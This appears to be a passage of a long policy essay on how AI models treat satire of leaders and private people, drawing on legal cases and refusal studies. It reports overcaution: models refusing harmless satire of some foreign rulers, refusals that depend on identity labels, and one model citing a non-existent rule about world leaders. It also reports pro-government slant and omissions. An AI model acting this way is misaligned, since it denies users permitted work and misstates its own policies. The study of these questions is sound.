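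The Board did not test that case. Its flyer prompt began by announcing a protest in the target's own jurisdiction, such as China. The models saw only the text of the prompt, which didn't mention Australia, so the natural reading was that someone in China was about to hand out flyers attacking Xi and could be arrested for it. A demonstrator in Brisbane would presumably mention the city, and might get a different answer.

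The rival explanation, then, is that the models were trying to keep users safe. The developers have not argued this in public. The Associated Press asked several of them for comment, but the report by Tang (2026), in *Meta Oversight Board study*, carries no replies. Engadget notes that the Board has no formal way to influence the companies it tested. (It depends on Meta for its funding, through a trust, but says that Meta had no role in the research, and Meta's Llama did not come out of it well.)

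Some of the evidence supports the safety explanation. When models advised against protesting, 57 per cent of the answers about restrictive governments explicitly mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent of those about permissive ones. Claude Sonnet 4's refusals about the Thai king and Xi also mentioned putting people in danger. Models also refused more requests for flyers, which people hand out in the street, than for limericks, which they can keep to themselves.

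But concern for users does not explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave a favourable answer about China's leaders and institutions in all 60 of its opinion responses. A model could advise a protester to stay at home for her safety without adding that the government had done a good job. Nor does concern for users explain why a model would cite a non-existent rule about all world leaders. A warning about Thailand's section 112 would protect a user in Bangkok better than a false statement about the model's policy on heads of state, and a user in Brisbane could ignore it.

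Training data is a third possible explanation. Tang describes a study, published in Nature in May 2026, which found that text shaped by governments can influence American models, especially in languages other than English. ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but when asked the same question in Chinese, it said the answer depends on the definition. The Board tested the models only in English, so if the same thing is happening with satire, its test probably caught only a small part of the effect.

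The Board does not claim to know which explanation is right. *An Export We Don't Want*, a shorter Oversight Board piece on the same research, suggests that many of the effects could come from poor checking by companies rather than deliberate censorship. It also holds that the cause makes little difference to the harm, since the laws involved are incompatible with human rights standards such as General Comment 34. That is true for the person who wanted the flyer, but the cause matters a great deal to a developer trying to fix the problem, because filtering propaganda out of the training data will not help if the refusals come from excessive caution.

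### Two more studies of public figures

A larger study suggests that refusals depend on the developer's home country as well as the target's. Noels, Bied and colleagues asked 14 models to "tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages (*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, 2025). Of 156,486 responses, 3.3 per cent were refusals. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often about people born in Russia. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, refused more often about Chinese figures than about others.

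Gemini showed the same tendency when its safety filters were on, refusing most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. This is nearly the opposite of the Board's result for Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote every flyer about Trump. The two teams tested different versions and asked for different things, but the filters may also have contributed, because the Board switched off the ones its cloud providers added. A filter built to avoid controversy at home could block satire of an American president, much as the underlying model refuses satire of a foreign king.

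Noels and colleagues also looked for what they call soft censorship, where a model answers but leaves out something that at least 80 per cent of the models mention. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often omitted things about them, so counting only refusals would make it look open. The Board's test could have the same problem, since a model can write a limerick about a ruler that leaves out everything he would mind.

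The study shows that models also refuse questions about people who are not powerful. DeepSeek refused to answer one about Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison. But these were requests for information rather than satire, and some of the refusals may only mean that the model had no information about the person.

In the other study, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo answer audience questions in the style of 112 people who had appeared on the BBC programme Question Time, about half of them politicians. The model received the question and the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article. The researchers then asked 948 British adults to rate real and imitation answers without telling them that some were fake.

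The participants rated GPT-4 Turbo's imitations as more authentic than the panellists' real answers. The difference was large when they saw one answer at a time and small when they saw both side by side. Polish may explain part of the difference, because the panellists were speaking live on television. But the participants did pay attention to who was supposed to be speaking, since they gave lower ratings to real answers attributed to the wrong person. The study estimates that about 13 per cent of the imitations took a different position from the real speaker's.

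GPT-4 Turbo did not refuse any of these imitations. *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024) first reported the results in July 2024, from a survey conducted that June, so they describe a model that is now very old. Together with the Board's results, they still suggest that developers have been careful about the wrong thing. Under the deception rule, a model would write a limerick about a politician, which deceives nobody, but would hesitate to write a sober paragraph in her voice giving an opinion she does not hold, which could deceive most readers.

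Both studies excluded private people by requiring a Wikipedia page. Noels and colleagues kept only people with an article in all six languages, and Herbold and colleagues dropped seven panellists who had no page.

### Adding the neighbour

The missing part of the Board's experiment, a comparison with satire of private people, would be easy to run. A tester could write pairs of requests that differ only in their target, such as a limerick about a president who dozes on the job and one about a neighbour who does the same. Both requests should supply the same few facts. The neighbours need invented names so that the test doesn't generate several hundred insulting poems about real private people.

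The model's training data includes the real president but not the neighbour, so a gap in how it treats them might reflect fame rather than office. A third version of each request, about an invented president of an invented country, would help separate the two. If the model mocks the invented president as freely as the neighbour but refuses to mock the real one, it is reacting to a name in its training data.

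The faults should vary between pairs and could include vanity and terrible singing. Accusations that readers might believe, such as theft from the church roof fund, belong in a separate analysis, because libel law gives a model some reason to treat the two targets in a pair differently. The real leaders should include Trump, King Charles, Xi and the Thai king, to connect the results with the Board's.

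A tester should measure how harsh each poem is, as well as whether the model refuses to write it. Graders could score harshness after someone has replaced the names and titles with blanks, so that they don't go easier on a line because it is about a king. This would catch a model that agrees to mock the president but writes a poem that would please him.

Under a literal reading of OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a model should refuse satire of the president and satire of the neighbour equally often. A model that follows the public-role rule should refuse satire of the neighbour more often. The Board's results make it quite likely that a model would be strictest about Xi, less strict about the neighbour and least strict about Trump, a pattern that none of the simple rules would describe.

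### How many jokes it would take

The number of requests depends on the size of the gap that the tester wants to detect. If a model refuses a share *p* of one group and a share *q* of the other, the number of independent requests needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

The 7.85 reflects the conventional choice of a 5 per cent risk of reporting a gap when none exists and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. For a gap as large as the Board's, 14 against 34 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3448 ÷ 0.04, or about 68. For 10 against 15 per cent, it gives 7.85 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025, or 683. A slightly more conservative version gives 71 and 686, so a tester would need about 70 or 685 requests per group. The second number is about ten times the first, mainly because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the gap.

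Matching the requests in pairs can reduce the number needed. If a model refused one member of a pair every time it refused the other, about 37 pairs would be enough to detect a difference between refusal rates of 14 and 34 per cent. If refusals within a pair were unrelated, matching would not reduce the number, so it is safer to plan for 70 pairs.

Repeating a prompt does not help much, because these formulas assume that each answer provides new information. The Board asked Llama 4 Maverick five times for a flyer about each of the ten named leaders. It refused all five times for three leaders, never for six, and once for Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. The first answer about each leader therefore provided nearly all the information in the 50 answers.

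Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of repeats and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. If *r* is 0.8, five repeats count as 5 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.2 independent answers. If *r* is 1, they count as one. Repeats still show how consistent a model is, but they can't replace new prompts.

By this standard, the Board's test is small for any single model. Each model produced up to 200 flyers and limericks about the restrictive places, but these came from 40 different prompts, fewer than 70. The prompts also shared two templates and five countries, so they were not fully independent of each other. The Board's regression accounted for the grouping by country and target, which is one reason its interval is so wide.

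A tester who asked about 685 presidents and 685 neighbours, once each, would send every model 1,370 requests, slightly fewer than the 1,400 the Board sent each of its models. The extra work would be in thinking of 685 jokes that are really different.

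## Satire aimed at ordinary people: a workplace cartoon and White House images

The Oversight Board left private people out of its test, but the European Court of Human Rights has ruled on a cartoon of people who were almost unknown outside their workplace. The court gave them more protection than it had given Meischberger, the politician in Mühl's painting.

### A newsletter at a bakery company

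A group of delivery men in Barcelona sued their employer, an industrial bakery, to be recognised as salaried employees. Two colleagues who represented the non-salaried delivery staff testified for the company. The judges call them A. and B. The men who had sued founded their own union in 2001, and the next year its newsletter reported that a tribunal had ordered the company to pay them unpaid wages.

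The cartoon on the cover showed the human resources manager, G., behind his desk with somebody on all fours underneath it, while A. and B. waited their turn to satisfy him. An article inside accused A. and B. of selling their fellow workers in court and compared them to guard dogs that roll over for a pat from their master. The union handed the newsletter out to staff and pinned it to its noticeboard on company premises. The company dismissed the men on the union's executive committee for serious misconduct. A Spanish court overturned the dismissal of two others because they had been on sick leave when the newsletter came out.

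Four of the men took the case to Strasbourg. In *Palomo Sánchez and Others v. Spain* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights held by twelve votes to five that Spain had not violated their freedom of expression by letting the dismissals stand. The majority accepted that the dispute mattered to everyone at the company and was not purely private. But they held that private individuals do not have to tolerate as much criticism as politicians or civil servants, and they distinguished criticism from insult. The men had also drawn and written their attack deliberately, instead of blurting it out in an argument. The majority thought the attack was meant more to punish colleagues for testifying than to win anything from the employer. They also thought that gross insults are especially disruptive among people who have to work together.

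Spain's government had also argued that the damage was worse because everyone who might read the newsletter knew the three people in it. Mühl's painting was nearly the opposite case, since hardly anyone still remembered Meischberger.

The five dissenters found the cartoon vulgar and tasteless but plainly satirical, and objected that the majority allowed unions less freedom than artists. They compared unions with the press, because both act as watchdogs. The newsletter attacked what A. and B. had done in a labour dispute, not their private lives. Nothing in the file suggested that any of the targets had sued. The company had imposed the harshest penalty available, dismissal without notice or compensation, which would discourage other union members from speaking.

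The dissenters were right about the penalty. Their defence of the drawing is less convincing, because even if it was fair to mock A. and B. for testifying, they shouldn't have had to walk past a picture of themselves queuing for sex. Neither group of judges asked whether the manager should have to tolerate more than A. and B., the two delivery men. He managed staff for a company that was fighting the cartoonists in court. A. and B. probably had much less power, but they had agreed to represent other workers and could expect criticism for how they did it.

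If one of the delivery men asked an image model for this cover today, the model could draw A. and B. as the dogs from the article, which would keep the accusation without the sex. It could also mention that a boss may fire people over such a cartoon, since someone angry enough to want one might not have considered that.

### When the president makes the joke

The delivery men mocked a manager who had more power than they did, whereas in October 2025 President Donald Trump mocked people protesting against him. Axios' *Trump posts fake video in "KING TRUMP" jet* (2025) reports that nearly seven million people joined "No Kings" rallies on 18 October. That evening Trump posted an AI-generated video of himself in a crown, flying a fighter jet and dumping brown sludge on protesters. One of them was recognisably Harry Sisson, a 23-year-old liberal influencer, according to the Washington Examiner's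 *Trump posts AI video of himself showering protesters with brown liquid*, and a White House account reposted the video with laughing emojis.

Axios' *Trump's AI memes testing limits between satire and misinformation* (2025) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson defending Trump's post: "He is using satire to make a point." Johnson added that Trump was not calling for the murder of his opponents. The White House communications director, Steven Cheung, described the video as Trump defecating on "these No Kings losers", which makes the point seem fairly weak. A critic quoted by Common Dreams called the video "debasement" rather than satire.

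Hours after Johnson spoke, Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman, posted an AI video of faeces landing on Johnson's head and called that satire too, according to The Independent's *Democrat posts video of poop on Mike Johnson’s head*. Politicians can answer each other this way and get into the newspapers. Someone who had carried a sign at a rally could also post a reply, but almost nobody who saw the president's video would see it.

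On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a more serious image than the sludge video, which at least looked absurd. Federal agents had arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had helped lead a protest during a church service in St. Paul, Minnesota. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looks calm. Thirty-three minutes later, the White House posted the same photograph with tears running down her face. An Associated Press fact check in the San Mateo Daily Journal, *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney*, found the lights and an agent's badge in identical positions in both pictures, so they did not show different moments.

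When asked whether someone had altered the picture, the White House press office did not deny it. It sent a link to a post in which an official, Kaelan Dorr, wrote that "the memes will continue", according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* reports that the image was highly realistic and had no watermark.

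David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell, thought that calling the picture a meme was an attempt to pass it off as a joke, like the cartoons the White House had posted before. *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026) also quotes Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team. Henry said that people who are always online would recognise a meme at once, while grandparents might not understand it but would ask their families because it looks real. Henry thus concedes the main objection, since not every grandparent will ask.

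The picture also fails as satire. The tears humiliate Levy Armstrong only if people believe she cried, whereas readers could find Hustler's story about Falwell funny without believing it.

An earlier White House picture, posted in March 2025, was a cartoon of a woman sobbing during her arrest, drawn in the style of the Japanese animation studio Studio Ghibli. NDTV identifies her as Virginia Basora-Gonzalez, a convicted fentanyl dealer. Nobody would mistake the drawing for a photograph, so the deception rule doesn't prohibit it. The remaining objection is that a government was making fun of someone it had just arrested, and only the power rule covers that directly.

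### Suing, replying and refusing

Levy Armstrong's lawyer called the altered photograph defamation. Goldman, the law professor who commented on the ChatGPT libel case, doubted that Levy Armstrong would win. In Gizmodo's *Can You Sue the White House Over an AI Deepfake?*, he says the government might call the picture a parody, an argument he considers sophistry but thinks could work. She would have to show that the tears damaged her reputation, although many people cry when the police arrest them. She is probably a public figure, in which case she would also have to prove actual malice.

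The government also has a defence that Hustler lacked, because the United States has not waived its immunity from libel and slander claims. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Foreign Service Officer’s Suit Over Failed Prosecution Tossed* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a federal court dismissed a former diplomat's suit over a failed prosecution because his claims amounted to libel and slander. Suing an official personally may not help, because the government can take the official's place as defendant if the statement was part of the job. A citizen who published a fake photograph of the president would have no such protection.

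Levy Armstrong could answer the picture in public. She released her own video of the arrest the next day, according to Fortune (2026), and she also had Noem's original photograph and the attention of national reporters. Software alone would not have settled whether the picture was authentic. The Intercept (2026) found that Google's detection tool first identified the crying picture as altered with Google's AI and later classified it as authentic. Her lawyer worried that the picture would prejudice potential jurors, and the criminal case was still in court in November 2026, as Burris reports in *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations*.

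Gizmodo asked several chatbots to add tears to her face. Gemini and ChatGPT did it, while Claude and Microsoft's Copilot refused. Claude explained that such an edit could misrepresent someone, which is a good reason to refuse whoever is asking. A rule based on power would have depended on knowing that the user worked for the White House, which such a user would have no need to mention. A model given only the words "make her cry" can still recognise that the result would be a false record of a real arrest.

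### What a neighbour lacks

Levy Armstrong once led the Minneapolis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and Sisson makes political videos for a living, so both can correct a falsehood more easily than the neighbour in the limerick, who has no followers to post a correction to. In *Gertz*, Justice Powell gave private people's limited ability to reply as one reason for protecting them.

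A cruel poem about a neighbour can also become most of what strangers know about him. A search for his name might turn up only the poem and an old running club result, while a president's name brings up thousands of pages, among which one more insult makes little difference. If the neighbour applies for a job, the employer may read the poem without knowing who wrote it or why, and he may never learn that it was the reason he didn't get an interview.

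The people who already know him are the best at spotting an absurd exaggeration. But their opinion also affects him every day, and they can be the quickest to believe a plausible rumour, since they know which parts of it fit. The Spanish government's argument about the bakery newsletter applies to a street or a school class as much as to a company.

Satire of a president is usually about something he did, such as signing a law or starting a war. If a neighbour has done nothing that affects other people, a joke about him can only be about his looks, habits or family. The joke may still be good, but the strongest argument for protecting satire, that citizens need to criticise those who govern them, doesn't apply to it.

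### Birthday roasts and bad landlords

A model should still sometimes mock private people, because much of the mockery people want is affectionate. Someone writing a speech for her brother's fortieth birthday wants jokes about his cooking and his hair, and a speech without them would disappoint him. Friends insult each other in group chats as a sign that they are close. The brother's consent matters, and the model cannot check it, but jokes about his cooking do little harm even if his sister is lying about the birthday.

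Private people can also have power over the person making the joke. A tenant whose landlord has ignored the mould in her bathroom for a year may want a limerick about it to send to the other tenants. The landlord holds no office and would probably count as a private figure if he sued her for libel, but he can raise her rent. His treatment of tenants is also worth criticising, although it matters only to the people in his buildings. A rule that protected every private person equally would favour him over her, much as the majority sided with the bakery.

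The model can write that limerick from the facts the tenant gives it. It should not invent a bribed inspector for a rhyme, and it doesn't need to mention the landlord's divorce. If the tenant uploads his photograph and asks for a caricature, the model could draw him as a mushroom growing on the bathroom wall, provided the product's rules on uploaded photos allow it.

### An experiment on who mocks whom

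Models already respond to the joker's identity as well as the target's. For *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), Kim, Son and colleagues wrote 80 templates for requests such as a joke from a [speaker] that mocks a [target]'s appearance. They filled the gaps with 33 identities in ten categories, including wealth, race, disability and profession, then swapped speaker and target. They sent five models 48,400 of these requests in total, plus 13,200 that named only a target. They used GPT-4o to identify refusals and checked its judgements against another model's and people's.

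Their main measure is the asymmetric refusal rate. If *RR*(A → B) is the share of requests that a model refuses when A jokes about B, then

asymmetric refusal rate = |*RR*(A → B) − *RR*(B → A)|

For example, four of the models refused software engineers' jokes about janitors 52 per cent of the time on average, and janitors' jokes about software engineers 22 per cent of the time, a gap of 30 percentage points. The table gives the gap for five pairs, and in each the models refused more often when the first group was the target.

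| Pair | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, wealthy | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Physically disabled, able-bodied | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| Black, White | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Janitor, software engineer | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 |
| Female, male | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |

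The paper's abstract describes the largest gap as refusing "up to 67.5% more often", but the figure is in percentage points. Across 80 templates, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 54 more requests from the wealthy speaker than from the poor one. These pairs also had the largest gaps in their categories, so a typical pair would have a smaller gap. Grok 4 had much smaller gaps than the other models except on race.

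Kim and colleagues also compared requests that named a speaker with requests that named only a target. Naming a janitor as the speaker lowered refusals by 15.4 points on average. Naming a straight speaker for a joke about bisexual people raised Claude's refusals by 20 points. The target was the same in each comparison, so the difference came from the supposed speaker.

This resembles the power rule, and models could have learned it without anyone writing it down as a rule, since their training data presumably contain plenty of advice that comedians should punch up and not down. But the models were using group labels as a substitute for power, and those labels can be misleading. Wealth gives a widow no power over a poor stranger, and a janitor may have plenty of power over tenants if he owns their building. Kim and colleagues want models to consider context, refuse malicious requests in both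 directions, and stop blocking harmless jokes because an identity word appears in them.

In another part of the study, the models wrote a listener's reply to a joke, and GPT-4o scored how well the listener took it. Listeners were generally most forgiving when the joke came from a friend, which fits the case for birthday roasts, and usually harshest when a subordinate joked to a boss. So although the models treated jokes aimed up the social hierarchy as more acceptable, they expected such jokes to go badly at work. That is probably realistic, as the case of the delivery men in Barcelona suggests. But a boss's likely annoyance isn't a good reason for a model to refuse, since refusing would protect the boss rather than the subordinate.

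The experiment concerned groups rather than named people, and many of its templates asked for stereotypes or open hostility. A limerick about a particular president who dozes on the job is a different kind of request because it criticises one man's conduct. The tested model versions also date from 2024 and 2025. But the same measure would work for roles. A tester could ask for a protester's joke about a president and a president's joke about a protester, then do the same with tenants and landlords. A model that followed the power rule would refuse to write the president's joke more often than the protester's.

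### Where satire ends

Calling a realistic sexual image satire should not excuse making it without the person's consent, whether it shows a president or a classmate. The federal Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images, including AI-made ones that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove the images within 48 hours of a valid request.

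The bakery cartoon would fall outside the Act because it was obviously a drawing, but a photorealistic version could fall within it. The criminal offence does not cover images of adults that are a matter of public concern, and a defendant might try to use that exception for a fake image of a politician. A developer has no reason to test the limits of that exception, because a satirist who wants to accuse a minister of selling favours can show him with a price tag instead.

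Sustained harassment is harder for a model to detect because each joke may be harmless on its own. A boy may laugh at one rhyme about his braces, but not at a new one every morning from a different account. The model usually has access only to the current conversation, but it should stop helping if the user says the boy has asked her to leave him alone, or if she wants thirty versions to post under his photographs.

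## Six rules applied to the same eight requests

A rhyme about a classmate's braces and a limerick about a president's policy both mock a named person, so a developer needs rules that lead to sensible responses to both. The table shows how a model would respond to these and six other requests under each of the six candidate rules.

Some of the rules need more detail before they can be applied. For equal treatment, we assume the developer allows ordinary mockery of anyone. For local law, the users are all in the United States except one in Australia. For consent, we use the strict version, in which the model needs the target's permission beforehand.

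| Request | Equal treatment | Public role | Power | Deception | Local law | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limerick on a president's policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if he agrees |
| The same on the king of Thailand, from a user in Australia | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes under Australian law, no under Thai law | Only if he agrees |
| Cartoon of a mayor as a clown | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the user lives there | Yes | Yes | Only if the mayor agrees |
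| Lifelike video of a prime minister taking a bribe, captioned "parody" | Same answer as for a neighbour | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear; libel law may apply | Only if the prime minister agrees |
| Sexualised cartoon of a leader | Same answer as for any other adult | Usually no | Yes | Yes | Usually yes | Only if the leader agrees |
| Birthday roast of a friend | Yes | Gentle jokes only | Unclear; friends are equals | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the friend agrees |
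| Mocking poem about a named classmate, to post at school | Yes | No | Depends who is stronger | Yes, without believable accusations | Usually yes | No |
| Cartoon of someone who went viral once | Yes | Only about the incident | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the person agrees |

No request gets the same answer under all six rules. The limerick about the president and the cartoon of the mayor come closest, because only the consent rule forbids them.

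### One standard for everyone

Equal treatment appeals to companies because they don't have to rank people. Jang wanted OpenAI's image policy to ignore status for this reason. Equal treatment is also easy to test. A model that followed it could not have produced the gap that the Oversight Board found between permissive and restrictive places.

The same poem does more damage to some people than to others. Derek Rucker, a marketing professor, and the psychologist Hooria Jazaieri tested whether humour softens criticism or makes it worse. They found that satire hurt a target's reputation more than direct criticism did, according to Kellogg Insight, a magazine from Northwestern University's business school. The broadcaster DW reports that the research involved six experiments with more than 4,000 participants. In some of them, according to The Psychologist, people saw memes about real or fictional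 targets with satirical captions, directly critical ones or no criticism. The researchers think satire does more harm because it dehumanises its targets, as people who laugh at a caricature can forget that its subject has complicated feelings.

If they are right, "it's only a joke" is a poor defence of the classmate's poem, since a fourteen-year-old has little reputation beyond the people in his year.

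The philosopher Benatar, in *Taking Humour (Ethics) Seriously, But Not Too Seriously*, observes that people often tolerate a true criticism more readily when it comes as a joke. That is compatible with the experiments, because the target may find the joke easier to take while everyone else thinks less of him.

A developer could protect the classmate and still treat everyone equally by refusing all harsh jokes, but this limits some users more than others. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) reports on workshops, held at the Edinburgh Fringe in 2023 and online, in which twenty professional comedians wrote with language models. The comedians said that safety filters reinforced dominant viewpoints by erasing minority groups and their perspectives, which they called a form of censorship. A ban on harsh jokes limits someone whose act relies on rude jokes about people in power more than someone who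 jokes about airline food.

Equal treatment works best on the bribe video. Few developers would let a model fake a lifelike video of a neighbour taking a bribe, so under this rule they couldn't let it fake one of the prime minister either.

### Conduct in office, and people with half a role

The public-role rule is strongest for a limerick about a president's tariffs, because he imposed them with powers given to him by voters, who will have to decide whether he keeps those powers. Nobody elected the king of Thailand, but he represents the state, and the European Court of Human Rights thought that role was enough to expose the king of Spain to criticism. The rule is also fairly practical for a model to apply, because the request usually makes clear whether a joke is about a leader's policy or his marriage.

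The sexualised cartoon usually fails, because a leader's body has nothing to do with the job. But a drawing of a minister in bed with an oil company is a comment on how the minister governs. The judges in the Vienna case split over a similar question, so a model is unlikely to answer this one consistently.

Satire of people with a partly public role is harder to judge. Benatar mentions calls for the comedian David Letterman to resign after he joked about a daughter of the politician Sarah Palin. The daughter held no office, but Benatar describes her as an advocate of abstinence before marriage who was herself an unmarried mother. The public-role rule would allow a joke about her advocacy but not one about her baby, and most comedians would want to combine the two.

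The man who went viral for shouting at a waiter has no public role and is known for a single public act. A developer could borrow the American idea of a limited-purpose public figure and let the model draw him shouting, as long as it leaves out his weight and his divorce. This works for one cartoon but doesn't address thousands of strangers joining in, which is the main thing that happens to such people.

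In *Living a Wisecracking Life*, David Shoemaker, a philosopher who defends mockery, and Will Franken, a comedian, discuss this problem. Shoemaker thinks shame is useful and that public figures now feel too little of it, but he calls it horrific when crowds shame somebody online for a minor breach. He would like people to talk less about punching up or down and more about piling on.

His metaphor fits AI models unusually well. A newspaper cartoonist draws the man once, while a popular image model might draw him ten thousand times in a weekend for users who each want one picture. No single request looks excessive, but the developer can count requests and could tighten the rule for a private person whose name suddenly appears in thousands of prompts. The model could also draw an anonymous customer screaming at a waiter instead of the real man, which would keep most of the joke.

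### Punching up and punching down

The opposite of punching down is "punching up", or mocking people more powerful than oneself. The classic statement of the idea is from the columnist Molly Ivins, who called satire "the weapon of the powerless against the powerful" in a 1991 interview quoted in Anarchaserver's *Punching up*. According to *Joke Capital vs. Punching Up/Punching Down* (2024), the dominant view in the ethics of humour is that people with less social capital may joke about people with more, while jokes in the other direction are a kind of bullying that entrenches injustice.

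Benatar makes a strong argument for applying this to rulers. He writes that tyrants have no moral complaint when people laugh at them, and that many despots ban such jokes because humour can undermine them. One of his examples is a joke from Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe, in which kidnappers threaten to soak the president in petrol and burn him unless somebody pays a ransom. A man collecting donations from drivers says that people are giving two or three gallons on average. A model that refused every violent joke about a leader would refuse this one, although Zimbabweans had few safer ways to say what they thought of Mugabe. Even joking was risky, since ridiculing him was a crime.

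The usual criticism is that nobody can reliably tell who is up. After the murders at the French satirical magazine Charlie Hebdo, many commentators condemned the killings but also accused the magazine of punching down. Electric Literature's *Charlie Hebdo and the Question of Comedy Punching Up or Down* objected that the direction of a punch is not always clear. A cartoon of Muhammad can attack religious authority or a minority in French suburbs, and can easily do both.

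Hietalahti (2024), in *Humanistic Ethics of Humor*, calls the principle commendable but argues that it fails as a universal rule because social hierarchies are fluid. He thinks punching up can be wrong and "kicking down" can be acceptable. As an example of how context changes the answer, Benatar says that jokes about white people may be more dangerous in Zimbabwe than in Sweden.

People may also decide whether a joke punches up or down after deciding whether they like the comedian. In *There is No Such Thing as "Punching Up" or "Punching Down"*, the essayist deBoer was puzzled by a tribute that said Norm Macdonald always punched up, because he remembered Macdonald's jokes about rape and Down syndrome.

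Political disagreement makes power even harder to measure. Opponents of a populist president see the most powerful man in the country, while his supporters may see an outsider under attack from newspapers, universities and judges. Each side then believes that only its own jokes target the powerful. In *The degenerative aesthetics of the dankest meme lords*, Bricker (2025) uses far-right memes to argue that satire's political orientation cannot be determined in advance. A developer that adopted the power rule because it believed satire favours the weak would be relying on a generalisation with large exceptions.

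Models are poor judges of power too. Kim and colleagues gave models jokes that didn't mention anyone's identity and asked them to infer the speaker's intention. The models judged it malicious 51.5 per cent of the time when a wealthy person told the joke to a poor one, but 31.2 per cent with the roles reversed. The gap for disability was even larger. When a white speaker told a black listener a joke about Chinese people, the models inferred malice in 73.1 per cent of cases, against 44.3 per cent when the black person told it to the white person. The models could have answered that they were uncertain but rarely did. A model that infers so much from identity labels shouldn't decide which of two named people has power over the other.

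Some philosophers have tried to replace the punching metaphor with something more precise. *In on the Joke* (2024) proposes that each person has "joke capital", a kind of insurance that covers certain jokes in certain settings. Someone who has worked for Jewish causes for years has more of it for a joke about Jews than a stranger does. Whether a joke is permissible depends on the joke, the teller, the audience and the setting. This describes well how people judge their acquaintances, but a model can examine only the joke and has to rely on what the user says about the teller, audience and setting.

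The Thai limerick raises a different problem for the power rule. If latitude depends on the target's power over the joker, a user in Bangkok, who could go to prison, gets more of it than a user in Australia, to whom the king can do almost nothing. A developer could avoid this by measuring the king's power over everyone in his country. But then the user's own position would no longer matter, and the power rule would be much the same as the public-role rule for officeholders.

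The power rule does add something about private people. Shoemaker thinks mockery is an effective way to fight bullies, and the classmate in the poem may be one. A girl he has tormented for a year has a better claim to the model's help than he would, but he could tell the model the same story about her.

### A caption on a bribe

The deception rule is the easiest to justify to people who disagree about politics. Almost nobody, whether or not they admire the prime minister, wants voters to believe in a bribe that never happened. Under this rule, the model doesn't have to decide who deserves mockery, and it can apply the same test in every country.

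Under this rule the bribe video fails despite its caption, because people lose captions when they share a clip and nothing else in the video signals a joke. It is weaker as satire than the fake Harris advertisement, whose script at least had her insulting herself. The bribe video shows a prime minister taking an envelope of cash from a man in a suit, which looks like a real crime. If the man were a two-metre cigarette packet with legs, the accusation would be more specific, since it would be about the tobacco industry, and nobody would mistake the video for real footage.

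But a test for deception doesn't rule out cruelty. A model using it would write a poem about a boy's braces and draw the sexualised cartoon, because neither contains a falsehood that anyone could believe.

Even writers who are permissive about humour would object to the poem. Benatar thinks jokes are wrong much less often than people suppose, and he gives little weight to offence on its own. But he counts embarrassment and feeling demeaned among the real harms of humour, and he thinks it is wrong to offend people without a benefit that justifies it. The classmates' amusement is a benefit on his account, but a small one compared with a term of misery for the boy. A limerick about a president might upset him just as much, but it may also help voters think about his policy.

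### Two laws for one limerick

One argument for the local-law rule is that it respects democratic decisions. A country's legislature, unlike an American or Chinese company, answers to the people who live there, so a company that ignores the country's speech laws replaces their decision with its own. Following the law can also keep users out of prison. Both arguments are weakest in countries with the harshest insult laws, because critics there can seldom change the government through elections.

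Applying the rule to the Australian's limerick requires deciding whose law governs it. The democratic argument supports Australian law, because Thai legislators do not represent Australians. Holz's ban on pictures of Xi Jinping shows how a company can end up enforcing another country's taboos that nobody in the user's country voted for.

Local law also gives the classmate little protection. Legislators leave parents and teachers to deal with most unkindness, so a model that wrote anything the law allowed would write the poem for almost any pupil who asked.

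### Friends and rulers

Consent is the right idea for the friend's birthday. Shoemaker points out that people often say they don't know someone well enough to tease her, and that a small tease can turn an acquaintance into a friend. He says that in his Midwestern family, teasing took the place of open declarations of love.

Consent of this kind is implicit in the relationship. A birthday roast is often a surprise, and asking the friend to approve each joke would spoil it, so the model has to rely on the user, who knows whether he would laugh about his baldness, cooking or bankruptcy. *Roasting Ethics* (2020) suggests that a successful roast draws attention away from a joke's content and towards how it is made. So an absurdly elaborate comparison about the friend's parking is safer and funnier than a flat statement that he is a bad driver.

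A model may also be too protective of a user's friend. Shoemaker argues that people who refuse to tease someone because of a disability exclude him from one of the main ways friends show affection. The Critic's review of his book *Wisecracks* calls the questions this raises uncomfortable, and strangers should not take his argument as permission. But if the user says the friend uses a wheelchair and constantly jokes about it, a roast that avoids the subject could embarrass him more than one that mentions it.

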